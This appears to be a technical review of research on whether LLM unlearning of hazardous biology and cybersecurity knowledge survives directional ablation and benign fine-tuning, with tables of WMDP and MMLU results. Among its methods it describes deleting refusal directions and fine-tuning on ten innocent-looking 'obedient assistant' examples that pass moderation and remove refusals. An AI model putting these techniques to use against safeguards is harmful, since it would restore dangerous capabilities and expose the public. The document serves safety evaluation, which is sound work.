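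Those results look at least as good as RMU's, although the weights still hold everything they held before. Anyone who controls the model can switch the redirection off. A model can therefore score near chance on WMDP and keep its MMLU score without having lost any knowledge.

### NPO and DPO

NPO has no target vector, and its loss depends only on output probabilities, so there was less reason to expect a single direction per layer to capture its effect. Łucki and colleagues nevertheless applied the same ablation to all three of their protected models. The biology results were (scores in per cent):

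| Zephyr-7B | WMDP before ablation | WMDP after | Gap recovered | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45% | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62% | 49.7 → 46.7 |

Removing the direction restored less of the score after NPO than after refusal training with DPO. Łucki and colleagues concluded from this, and from similar results with their other attacks, that NPO shows signs of deep unlearning.

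Ablation lowered MMLU scores by 6.5 points for NPO and 3 points for DPO, so it damaged both models while it lifted the suppression, and some of the damage probably affected the biology answers too. Deleting RMU's direction does little damage because that direction is random, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically contains only about 1/64 of the length of an unrelated vector. The NPO and DPO directions come from training, and they may overlap with directions the model uses for other purposes.

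The exact figures are also unstable. A second set of results in the same paper gives 56.1% instead of 50.7% for DPO with directions from the original model, which would raise the share of the gap recovered from 62% to 77%. For NPO, directions found without the original model worked better in one case, reaching 49.4%, or 57% of the gap, with Wikipedia text as the harmless comparison.

Ablating the direction at a single layer raised the NPO and DPO scores to at most about 38%, at layer 15. Łucki and colleagues infer that all layers can detect dangerous inputs to some extent. The contrast with RMU fits the design of the methods, since NPO and DPO train on an output loss, which can change layers throughout the network.

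In cybersecurity, ablation failed on the NPO model. The WMDP score dropped from 32.7% to 23.4%, and the MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Deleting directions at every layer had broken the model, so the result can't show whether the knowledge was still there. When Łucki and colleagues deleted only one direction at layer 15, MMLU stayed at 55.4% and the WMDP score rose to 35.0%. This recovered 23% of the gap, but the gap was less than ten points, too small to support much of a conclusion. The DPO model recovered 37% of its gap, which was also small.

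A later test suggests that NPO's resistance was specific to the models that Łucki and colleagues trained. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports ablations of nine unlearned models, again using a direction for each layer and access to the original model. Two had been unlearned with NPO. Their biology scores had fallen from 64.5% to 28.8% and 27.0%, and ablation raised them to 62.4% and 61.0%, recovering 94% and 91% of the loss. In cybersecurity they recovered 92% and 90%, whereas two DPO models recovered only 80%. This reverses the order that Łucki and colleagues found.

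The retain term may explain the difference. Łucki and colleagues used one that rewarded correct predictions, whereas the two later NPO models were trained with one that kept their predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. The later term may have preserved more of the network for the ablation to uncover. The results for these attacks don't include MMLU scores, so it is unclear how much damage the ablations did.

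Each of these nine models had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, and directions calculated from cybersecurity questions also restored much of the biology score, to between 46.4% and 61.7%. The suppression of the two fields must therefore overlap, which would be surprising if unlearning had removed each field separately. For RMU, part of the overlap may come from how it draws its vectors. Two random vectors with many entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so deleting one removes much of the other.

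### A test on six Llama models

Most of these experiments used Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. In August 2026, a single researcher published a test of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. The test has not been peer reviewed, but it is unusually useful here because it applies both refusal directions and unlearning directions to the same models.

All six models had unlearned the biology part of WMDP, and other groups had already released them. Three used RMU, NPO and gradient difference, one each. Two more, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, added ILU to RMU and to NPO, which was meant to make the unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. The sixth, IDK-AP, had learned to answer hazardous questions with "I don't know" while preserving its other answers.

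To check that any recovery depended on the chosen direction, the researcher also deleted random directions and a matched control, which was constructed in the same way as the direction under test. If deleting an arbitrary direction were enough to undo the suppression, these controls would have raised the score too. They produced no significant recovery.

For the unlearning directions, the researcher followed Arditi and Chughtai and compared each model's activations on hazardous prompts with the original's. The original scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. These were the best results (scores in per cent):

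| Llama-3-8B | Gap recovered | WMDP biology before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6 → 56.4 |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3 → 57.9 |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0 → 53.9 |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9 → 42.1 |

MMLU scores stayed flat. Gradient difference and NPO-ILU showed no confirmed recovery.

The RMU result is close to what Arditi and Chughtai found on Zephyr, and well below the complete recovery that Łucki and colleagues achieved with a direction for each layer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text later restored more of this model's score, so removing the direction had not recovered all the knowledge left in the model.

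The researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each of NPO, NPO-ILU, gradient difference and IDK-AP. Reporting the best of 16 attempts exaggerates small gains, so IDK-AP's true recovery may be less than 7 points, but this can't explain NPO's gain of 30 points. However, the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, both before and after the ablation. After the ablation, the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D favoured the right answers again, but a user would have learned nothing by asking it a question. The researcher also read some of the RMU models' newly correct answers and judged that fewer than half had sound reasoning behind them.

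### Deleting the refusal direction from unlearned models

The same researcher also looked for a refusal direction in each of the six models and tested it on held-out harmful requests. Only ILU-RMU had a clean one. Deleting it lowered the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0% but did not raise its WMDP biology score. The 95% confidence interval ruled out any gain above 1.4 percentage points, which is less than 4% of the gap. Deleting an unlearning direction from the same model had recovered 61% of the gap.

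None of the other models could be tested properly. In the RMU model, deleting the refusal direction only partly reduced refusals. The NPO, NPO-ILU and gradient difference models were too incoherent for their refusal rates to mean much, although the gradient difference model did refuse less often after the deletion. IDK-AP complied with nearly all harmful requests even before the deletion, whereas the original Llama had refused 98% of them. Training IDK-AP to say "I don't know" to hazardous biology questions had apparently destroyed its general tendency to refuse.

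For ILU-RMU, then, refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms. This is expected given RMU's use of a random vector, but it may not hold for methods that train a model to decline. Testing such a method would require a model that still refuses reliably and has a refusal direction that can be cleanly deleted. The IDK-AP model did not refuse reliably, so it could not provide this test.

WMDP's multiple-choice format also limits what the result can show. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines refusal directions in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice and open questions, and concludes that making a model answer with a letter suppresses refusal. If ILU-RMU behaves the same way, its refusal mechanism was hardly active during the WMDP test, so deleting the direction would have had little effect. Refusal would still not be the cause of the low score, but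 it could be a second barrier when someone asks the same questions in open form.

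## Fine-tuning on a few harmless examples

Benign fine-tuning means training the unlearned model further on harmless data that does not contain the forgotten knowledge. Unlike directional ablation, it does not require the original model or knowing how unlearning changed the network. Both methods first attracted attention as ways to weaken refusals.

### Harmless data and refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models of the time on widely used collections of harmless instructions and helpful answers. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5.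 The share of replies with the worst rating rose in every case (per cent before and after fine-tuning):

| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals but did not eliminate them. Openly harmful data weakened them far more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful requests with compliant answers raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents.

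The content of fine-tuning data does not reliably predict its effect, however. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model adopts the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant and carries out innocent requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, yet fine-tuning on them raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama-2. A provider that screens uploaded data for dangerous content would miss such examples. Mixing refusals into the training data only partly helped. With 500 added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate was 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

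Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of ordinary data. The model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training it purely to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Under either explanation, the model only has to lose its habit of refusing, which requires no new knowledge.

Later refusal training has not solved the problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to refuse harmful requests, some with methods meant to withstand attacks. All were vulnerable to interventions on their activations or weights, including a short fine-tuning run on harmless data.

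### Recovering knowledge or learning it again

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a higher score afterwards might mean only that the model has learned the subject again.

The first fine-tuning test of RMU could not establish whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, because they had found Zephyr difficult to fine-tune on plain running text. After applying RMU, they trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss levelled off, and its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. But the model could have learned at least some of the answers from that text, so the test showed only that RMU does not stop someone from teaching the model the subject.

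Later experiments used data less and less related to the hazardous knowledge. Such data could teach the model less about the test questions, so more of any recovery must come from knowledge already in the weights.

### Public articles on neighbouring subjects

For *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University picked 15 WMDP questions whose answers the model had unlearned and found public articles related to each. A GPT model used these articles to write paragraphs of general background on the hazardous subjects, such as an explanation of what influenza A is. The researchers made sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question.

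They unlearned biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B with five methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, and then fine-tuned the results on these paragraphs. For the test, they drew 70 WMDP questions at random and deleted the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92. These are the scores for versions that Hu and colleagues had unlearned with LoRA:

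| Zephyr-7B | Score after unlearning | Score after fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

NPO had no advantage over gradient ascent here, even though it had seemed the most resistant method in Łucki and colleagues' ablation experiments. Hu and colleagues found that unlearning with LoRA, which trains relatively few parameters, made recovery easier. But unlearning that changed all the weights also failed to prevent recovery. The score of one such model, unlearned with gradient ascent, rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

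In a separate example, fine-tuning an unlearned Zephyr on two public health articles about influenza restored its ability to answer a hazardous question about the virus. The original model's answer had scored 8, and the unlearned model's garbled answer scored 1. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a detailed answer that again scored 8 and included information that was not in either article.

The models had to write out their answers, so this test is closer to what an attacker would want than a multiple-choice test. But another language model scored the answers on how relevant and useful they seemed, so a fluent answer with wrong details could score well. The results are therefore better evidence that the models could discuss the subjects again than that their facts were right.

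With RMU, however, Hu and colleagues could easily restore multiple-choice performance but could not get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material. Fine-tuning also worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had disturbed. Most other fine-tuning results for RMU come from multiple-choice tests, so they may overstate how much usable text an attacker would get.

### A simplified case with pairs of names

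Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token in a forget text, given the tokens before it, but they do not specifically break the associations between different parts of the text. Hu and colleagues explain their results by these associations, which may bring back the rest of the text if the model relearns one part.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7b to memorise sequences of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned these sequences until the model stopped producing the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same sequences cut off straight after "Anthony", so "Mark" did not appear in the data. As the model became more likely to produce "Anthony" again, it also became more likely to follow it with "Mark".

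The speed of the recovery depended on how often the pair had occurred in the original training data. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the model produced the pair after 7, 12 and 17 steps of fine-tuning (one step is one adjustment of the weights):

| Fine-tuning | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
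| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

If real knowledge works the same way, facts that textbooks and papers often mention together with ordinary biology should return quickly, while a detail from a single paper might not return at all. An average WMDP score would not show this difference.

The data in this experiment came from the forget set itself, so it was not harmless in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning with other texts. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every case. A list of women's names did so in 20% of cases, and both gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in 9%. Without fine-tuning, the pair never came back. They conclude that related data works better but even unrelated data has some effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), by contrast, attributes more of the effect to sentence structure than to topic.

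### General biology

Łucki and colleagues moved a step further away, to the biology retain set. They fine-tuned their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA on between 5 and 1,000 examples. Ten examples from the retain set were enough to recover most of the WMDP biology score, which had been 64.4% in the original model. In a separate comparison, they used five examples from the forget set (scores in per cent, with the gap recovered in brackets):

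| Zephyr-7B | Before fine-tuning | Ten retain-set examples | Five forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 (92%) | 62.4 (94%) |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 (80%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 (66%) | 47.4 (51%) |

Fine-tuning on the ten harmless examples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. Training on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored all three models' biology scores.

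The RMU model's score rose by 31.7 points after fine-tuning on ten examples, which means it answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten short texts could not contain that many answers even if they were about the right subject, so they cannot have taught the model what it needed. The same reasoning applies to most of the recovery from five forget-set examples, although the forget set includes papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. It is less conclusive for 1,000 examples, which could teach a model a fair amount of biology.

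The NPO model recovered least from the small samples, as it had in the ablation experiments, but its score rose when Łucki and colleagues used more data. If NPO had removed the knowledge that the WMDP questions test, 1,000 general biology examples would have had to replace all of it. It seems more likely that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights and was only harder to recover.

Che and colleagues found that a single step of fine-tuning could restore much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight stages of unlearning, which gave 65 models including one released by another group. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five through the prompt and six through the activations or weights, then examined the best model from each method more closely. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology test,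 and the unlearned models scored between 24% and 32%. One step of fine-tuning on 64 texts from the biology retain set raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

A single step adjusts the weights once, in a direction averaged over all 64 texts, so the model has even less opportunity to learn new facts than in the runs by Łucki and colleagues.

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning suffice to undo the best unlearning methods. They describe all their fine-tuning runs as taking no more than 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of runs includes several with 25 or 50 steps and 400 examples. All the runs of 16 steps or fewer used biology papers, from either the forget set or the retain set. The only run on text from outside biology used 400 Wikipedia passages and took 50 steps.

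The recovery also varied between unlearning methods. The attacks targeted the model's activations or weights, and some trained it on hazardous papers. After the most damaging attack, RMU's score rose from 26% to 57%. The score of ELM, which trains a model to imitate someone who does not know the subject, rose from 24% to 71%, slightly above the original model's score. TAR largely resisted fine-tuning, but the model it produced struggled to write fluent text.

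Across the 65 models, those that recovered more hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on Wikipedia also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. This correlation was weaker but still present for a confidential prompt attack by the UK AI Security Institute. Suppression that harmless training easily undoes is therefore a warning sign even for closed models, whose users can only send prompts. The 65 models all come from the same original model, and most are successive stages of the same unlearning runs, so the correlation may not carry over to other models.

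### How unrelated the retain set is

The retain-set examples, which Łucki and colleagues describe as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, do not contain the hazardous answers but do overlap somewhat in subject. Li and colleagues assembled the biology retain set from papers in many areas of general biology, leaving out every paper in the forget set and using keywords to screen out the topics of the WMDP questions. This filter removes papers that name a dangerous topic but leaves what virology shares with the rest of biology, such as vocabulary, laboratory methods and writing style.

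RMU's designers used Wikipedia text instead of their own biology retain set because of this kind of overlap. Fine-tuning on that biology set after unlearning causes the relearning they were trying to avoid. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which they considered the least related of their datasets, but the ten-example scores come from fine-tuning on general biology.

For two of the three methods, the examples also matched the test's format. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on running text, but they fine-tuned the NPO and DPO models on four-option multiple-choice questions, the format WMDP uses. These two models had learned to avoid the correct option on hazardous questions in this format. The new examples trained them to choose the correct option on harmless questions, which may have been enough to weaken that avoidance.

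These questions also came from the same generated collection as the harmless questions in the original NPO and DPO training. Fine-tuning on them continued the training on harmless questions without the part that suppressed hazardous answers.

None of this could have supplied the answers to the hazardous questions, so the results show that much of the knowledge was in the weights. But they are weak evidence that data with nothing in common with the test would have restored that knowledge in the NPO and DPO models. The comparison between methods is also uneven. The RMU model recovered the most without any practice in the test format, so its suppression may be even more fragile, relative to the others, than the scores suggest.

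### School mathematics

The researcher who tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in August 2026 removed both links. The fine-tuning data was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They have nothing to do with biology, and their solutions are worked calculations rather than a choice between four letters. As a control, the researcher fine-tuned the original Llama in the same way. The original model had scored 73.2% on WMDP biology before any fine-tuning (scores in per cent):

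| Llama-3-8B | WMDP biology before → after | Gap recovered | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 92% | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 61% | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 59% | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 48% | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 37% | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 14% | 47.3 → 41.1 |

The RMU model recovered 92% of the gap, the same share Zephyr recovered from ten general biology texts. So for RMU, the fine-tuning data doesn't have to match the test's subject or format. The model's MMLU score fell by 3.3 points, so it did not simply become better at answering questions. The experiment does not show how few mathematics problems would have been enough, and it still needs to be repeated with other datasets and models.

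Fine-tuning recovered 92% from the RMU model, compared with 57% from deleting an unlearning direction. For the NPO model, deleting a direction recovered more, 64% compared with 48%. Each intervention evidently missed knowledge that the other recovered, so neither gives an upper limit on what an unlearned model still has in its weights.

The two versions with ILU, which was meant to protect unlearning against later fine-tuning, recovered less than plain RMU and plain NPO. But ILU-RMU still regained more than half of what it had lost.

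General damage to the model confounds the large apparent recovery in the gradient difference result. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 24.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. It could not answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so its low WMDP score didn't show that it had selectively lost hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning then raised its MMLU score by 29.8 points, slightly more than the 27.7 points it gained on WMDP.

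Fine-tuning on school mathematics cannot have taught the model law or virology, so much of the knowledge behind both gains was probably already in the weights. But the result can't show that fine-tuning undid a specific suppression of hazardous biology, because it may simply have repaired general damage to the model.

As with ablation, a higher score for NPO or NPO-ILU does not mean that a user could get a sensible answer from either model, because both are incoherent.

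The researcher read a small sample of the newly correct answers after fine-tuning, without blinding, and found much the same pattern as after ablation, when fewer than half of such answers had sound reasoning. Some of this incoherence comes from unlearning itself. In the larger sample from the ablation experiments, even on questions the RMU model answered correctly both before and after ablation, 37% of its answers were self-contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Fine-tuning can therefore restore the model's ability to pick the right option without repairing other damage from unlearning.

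IDK-AP, the model trained to say "I don't know", gained only 5.2 points, and ablation had also recovered little from it. It may have lost more of the knowledge than the other models. However, its MMLU score was already low before fine-tuning and then fell by another 6.2 points, the largest drop of the six models, and damage on that scale could have cancelled part of a recovery in biology. Fine-tuning IDK-AP on general biology, as Łucki and colleagues did with their models, would show whether data closer to the subject recovers more.

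## Why harmless data and small weight changes undo unlearning

Fine-tuning on either general biology texts or school mathematics problems restored much of what unlearning had suppressed, although neither contained the answers. Researchers have suggested that the harmless data may share a topic with the suppressed knowledge, or only the form of its sentences. They have also suggested that unlearning may only make a small addition to the network that almost any further change disturbs, in which case the choice of data would matter much less.

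### Shared topic

In the experiments with pairs of names, related text restored a forgotten pair more reliably than unrelated text. Members of the same Carnegie Mellon group later tested the effect of topic more systematically with *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should retain. They argue that the usual forget and retain questions overlap so little that they make unlearning look more precise than it is.

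One part of BLUR mixes the two kinds of question. In one test, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set, leaving the right answer unchanged. An RMU model's accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that a single hazardous term is enough to set off RMU's noise.

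The other part consists of harmless fine-tuning data at three levels of relevance. For WMDP, the most relevant set contains the background paragraphs from the group's earlier experiments. The middle set is college biology written by a language model, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. Hu and colleagues made similar sets for two other benchmarks, one on knowledge of the Harry Potter novels and the other, RWKU, on facts about 200 famous people. They left out TOFU because it covers invented authors, which makes it hard to grade how relevant other texts are.

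They scored each answer by its overlap with the original model's answer to the same question. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer:

| Benchmark and method | Unlearned | High relevance | Middle | Mock Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
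| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more relevant data tends to recover more knowledge. The scores on WMDP and Harry Potter follow that order, but RWKU fits less well. Its middle set, about popular car brands, restored answers about celebrities as effectively as text about films and celebrities did, which is hard to explain by topic.

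The score also measures wording rather than knowledge. After gradient ascent, the model's answers to the WMDP questions had a perplexity of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model, so most of these answers were gibberish. Fine-tuning that only made the model fluent again would restore common words and raise the overlap, even if the facts were wrong.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in how BLUR compares fine-tuning sets. BLUR reports the score after one pass through each set, but the sets differ in size, so a model trained on a larger set gets more weight updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training. In a model unlearned with NPO and tested on WMDP, recovery from training on college biology overtook recovery from training on the more relevant paragraphs after two steps.

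They therefore repeated the experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, gave every set the same number of steps, and took the best score from each run. Relevant data lost most of its advantage. The middle set often did nearly as well as the most relevant one, and on Harry Potter even mock Latin recovered about as much as the other two. Taking the best score inflates the results somewhat, but for all three sets.

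### Shared sentence form

Yoon and colleagues propose that recovery depends mainly on how closely the harmless sentences resemble the forgotten ones in form. They measure this by counting edits:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Where was she born?" has 19 characters and needs one deletion to become "Where was he born?", so the similarity is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences. Unrelated texts still score above zero because some characters match by chance. Mock Latin, for example, has a similarity of 0.18 to the WMDP forget set.

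Their main experiment uses TOFU, whose invented biographies make it possible to vary topic and form separately. A version of Llama-2-7b-chat had learned all 200 authors through fine-tuning, and Yoon and colleagues made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether it could still name these authors when given details such as a date and place of birth. Before testing, they fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

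- The topical set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Its similarity to the test questions was 0.23.
- The set with the same form asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned. Its similarity was 0.45.

The set with the same form restored more names than the topical set with all three unlearning methods tested, which were gradient ascent, NPO and an older method called SCRUB. In one comparison, the model gave none of the forgotten names after 47 steps on the topical set, but 20% of them after 11 steps on the set with the same form and 80% after 23. With only ten authors to forget, each name changes the figure by about ten points, but the difference is far too large to come from one or two names.

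The topical set contained the forgotten names, because its questions named an author and asked where they were born. The test instead gave a birthplace and asked for the author's name. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the ten authors. After training on either set, it gave none of the names, so the names the unlearned model recovered must have survived in its weights.

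But the two sets differ in more than form. Questions about other authors' names also ask for the same kind of fact, so they train the model to retrieve a name from a date and place of birth. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of familiar wording from that of training on this task. The model's original training on the biographies also included those exact questions.

### Gradients and templates

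To explain the difference, Yoon and colleagues compared gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Let g be the gradient on the harmless data, f the gradient on the forgotten answers, and η the size of a small step. Then one step on the harmless data changes the loss on the forgotten answers by approximately:

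change in loss = −η (g·f)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, g·f is positive, and training on the harmless data also makes the forgotten answers more probable. In all three unlearned models, the name questions produced a gradient much closer to that of the forgotten answers than the topical questions did. The activations at the last token were also more similar. More names came back where these similarities were higher.

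The match probably arises because unlearning acted mainly on the wording. Most of the forgotten answers open with the same few phrases, such as "The author's full name is", and differ only in the name at the end. Yoon and colleagues found that, during unlearning, the prediction loss grew faster on these template words than on the names, which means that unlearning suppressed the template more strongly. When they supplied the opening of an answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names makes the model use the template again, which also restores the forgotten names.

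If so, varying the wording before unlearning should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set, a step they call syntactic diversification. This lowered the questions' similarity to the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, fine-tuning on those name questions no longer brought back any names, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer worked either. Unlearning also needed fewer steps and so did less damage. The model's average score on the biographies it was supposed to keep was 0.31 instead of 0.16.

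This test favours the remedy because the harmless data used in the attack follows the one template that the paraphrased forget set avoided. Harmless data written in as many forms as the paraphrases would be a harder test.

### Beyond invented authors

The model learned TOFU's facts in a short fine-tuning run on uniform questions and answers. Models learn real biology from many texts that phrase it differently, so a single template is unlikely to control access to that knowledge. Yoon and colleagues therefore also tested knowledge that models had acquired in their original training.

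One test asked an unlearned Llama-2-7b ten Harry Potter trivia questions. Training it on paragraphs about the novels barely changed its scores, even though the paragraphs contained answers to five of the questions. Training it on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised its scores substantially. But some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, which recovery alone can't explain. This Llama had not been trained as a chat model, and the trivia probably also taught it to answer questions.

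The WMDP experiment used Zephyr-7B, with the biology and cybersecurity forget sets unlearned by gradient ascent. The test was five questions about a few paragraphs in the forget set, taken from a review article on an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. One fine-tuning set kept sentences from these paragraphs but replaced the words that would answer the questions with unrelated ones. For example, cells became viaducts and kayaks. The other set imitated the form of the five questions but was also nonsense. Fine-tuning on the altered sentences restored nearly all of the original performance after about 24 steps, while fine-tuning on the imitation questions restored much less.

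Recovery here depended on how closely the fine-tuning data resembled the forgotten text rather than the test, so it is less likely that fine-tuning merely taught the model the test format. But the altered sentences still named the enzyme and mentioned its catalytic ion, so they kept some connection to the topic. The experiment used only five questions about one article and a single unlearning method, which makes it weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in general.

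This explanation fits less well with the recovery after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Worked calculations differ from virology papers in both topic and form, yet training on them restored most of what an RMU model had lost. Similar sentences may speed up recovery, and may account for most of it when the unlearning method suppresses fixed phrases, but recovery evidently doesn't require them.

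### Neurons that suppress the answer

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the return of unlearned knowledge to the unlearned network instead of the data. An unlearning method can make an answer less probable by weakening the neurons that support it, or by leaving those neurons unchanged and strengthening others that suppress it. Yang and colleagues call the suppressing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons". These are existing neurons whose effect has changed, since training adds no new ones.

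To tell the two cases apart, they estimate each neuron's influence on the probability P of the correct answer. If h is the neuron's activation, then:

influence = h × (change in P per unit change in h)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and each additional unit would raise P by 0.03. Its influence is 0.06, roughly how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were silent. A negative influence means the neuron makes the answer less likely. Positive influences should shrink if unlearning erased knowledge, while negative influences should grow if it hid the knowledge.

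Yang and colleagues applied this to two chat models with three billion weights each, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. The models had to forget facts about celebrities from FaithUn, a set of 664 questions. With most unlearning methods, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. After unlearning with gradient difference, the positive influences shrank only in the last layers. The new negative influences were mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that decide which earlier tokens each token reads from. Suppression there could leave the stored fact unchanged but stop the model from connecting it with a name.

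A related measurement also suggests that the knowledge is hidden. Yang and colleagues read predictions off the intermediate layers and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. A model that had never learned the fact should rank the correct answer higher half the time. Layers 18 to 27 of the gradient difference model ranked it higher only about 20% of the time. The network must still be able to distinguish the two answers to rank the correct one lower that consistently.

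They then fine-tuned the unlearned models in two ways. One used 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the collection of harmless instructions that also weakens refusals. The other used a tenth of the forget set and tested the model on the rest. They scored only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model started at 0%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards:

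| Unlearning method | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca | Llama, part of forget set | Qwen, part of forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.7 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 52.6 |
| Gradient difference | 33.3 | 23.3 | 48.1 | 27.8 |
| DPO | 15.3 | 36.4 | 31.6 | 47.6 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 14.3 | 23.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| SSIUU | 13.3 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 |

Yang and colleagues take the Alpaca results as a sign that harmless data brings the knowledge back. However, each question has three options, so a model that had begun to guess would get about 33% right. Among these results, only the one for gradient ascent on Qwen is clearly higher. Several results from training on part of the forget set are well above 33%, which is better evidence that the knowledge survived. The forget set has only about 33 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

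SSIUU, in the last row, is the defence that Yang and colleagues built on their explanation. It adds a penalty to gradient difference:

SSIUU loss = gradient difference loss + λ × sum of (influence before the step − influence now)²

The sum covers only weights whose influence on the forgotten answers is negative, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Building up suppression now adds to the loss, so training has to weaken the weights that support the answer. Positive influences shrank more widely across the layers than with gradient difference alone, and negative ones grew less. Later training on part of the forget set barely changed the pattern of influences (the correlation between before and after was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for NPO and 0.73 for gradient ascent).

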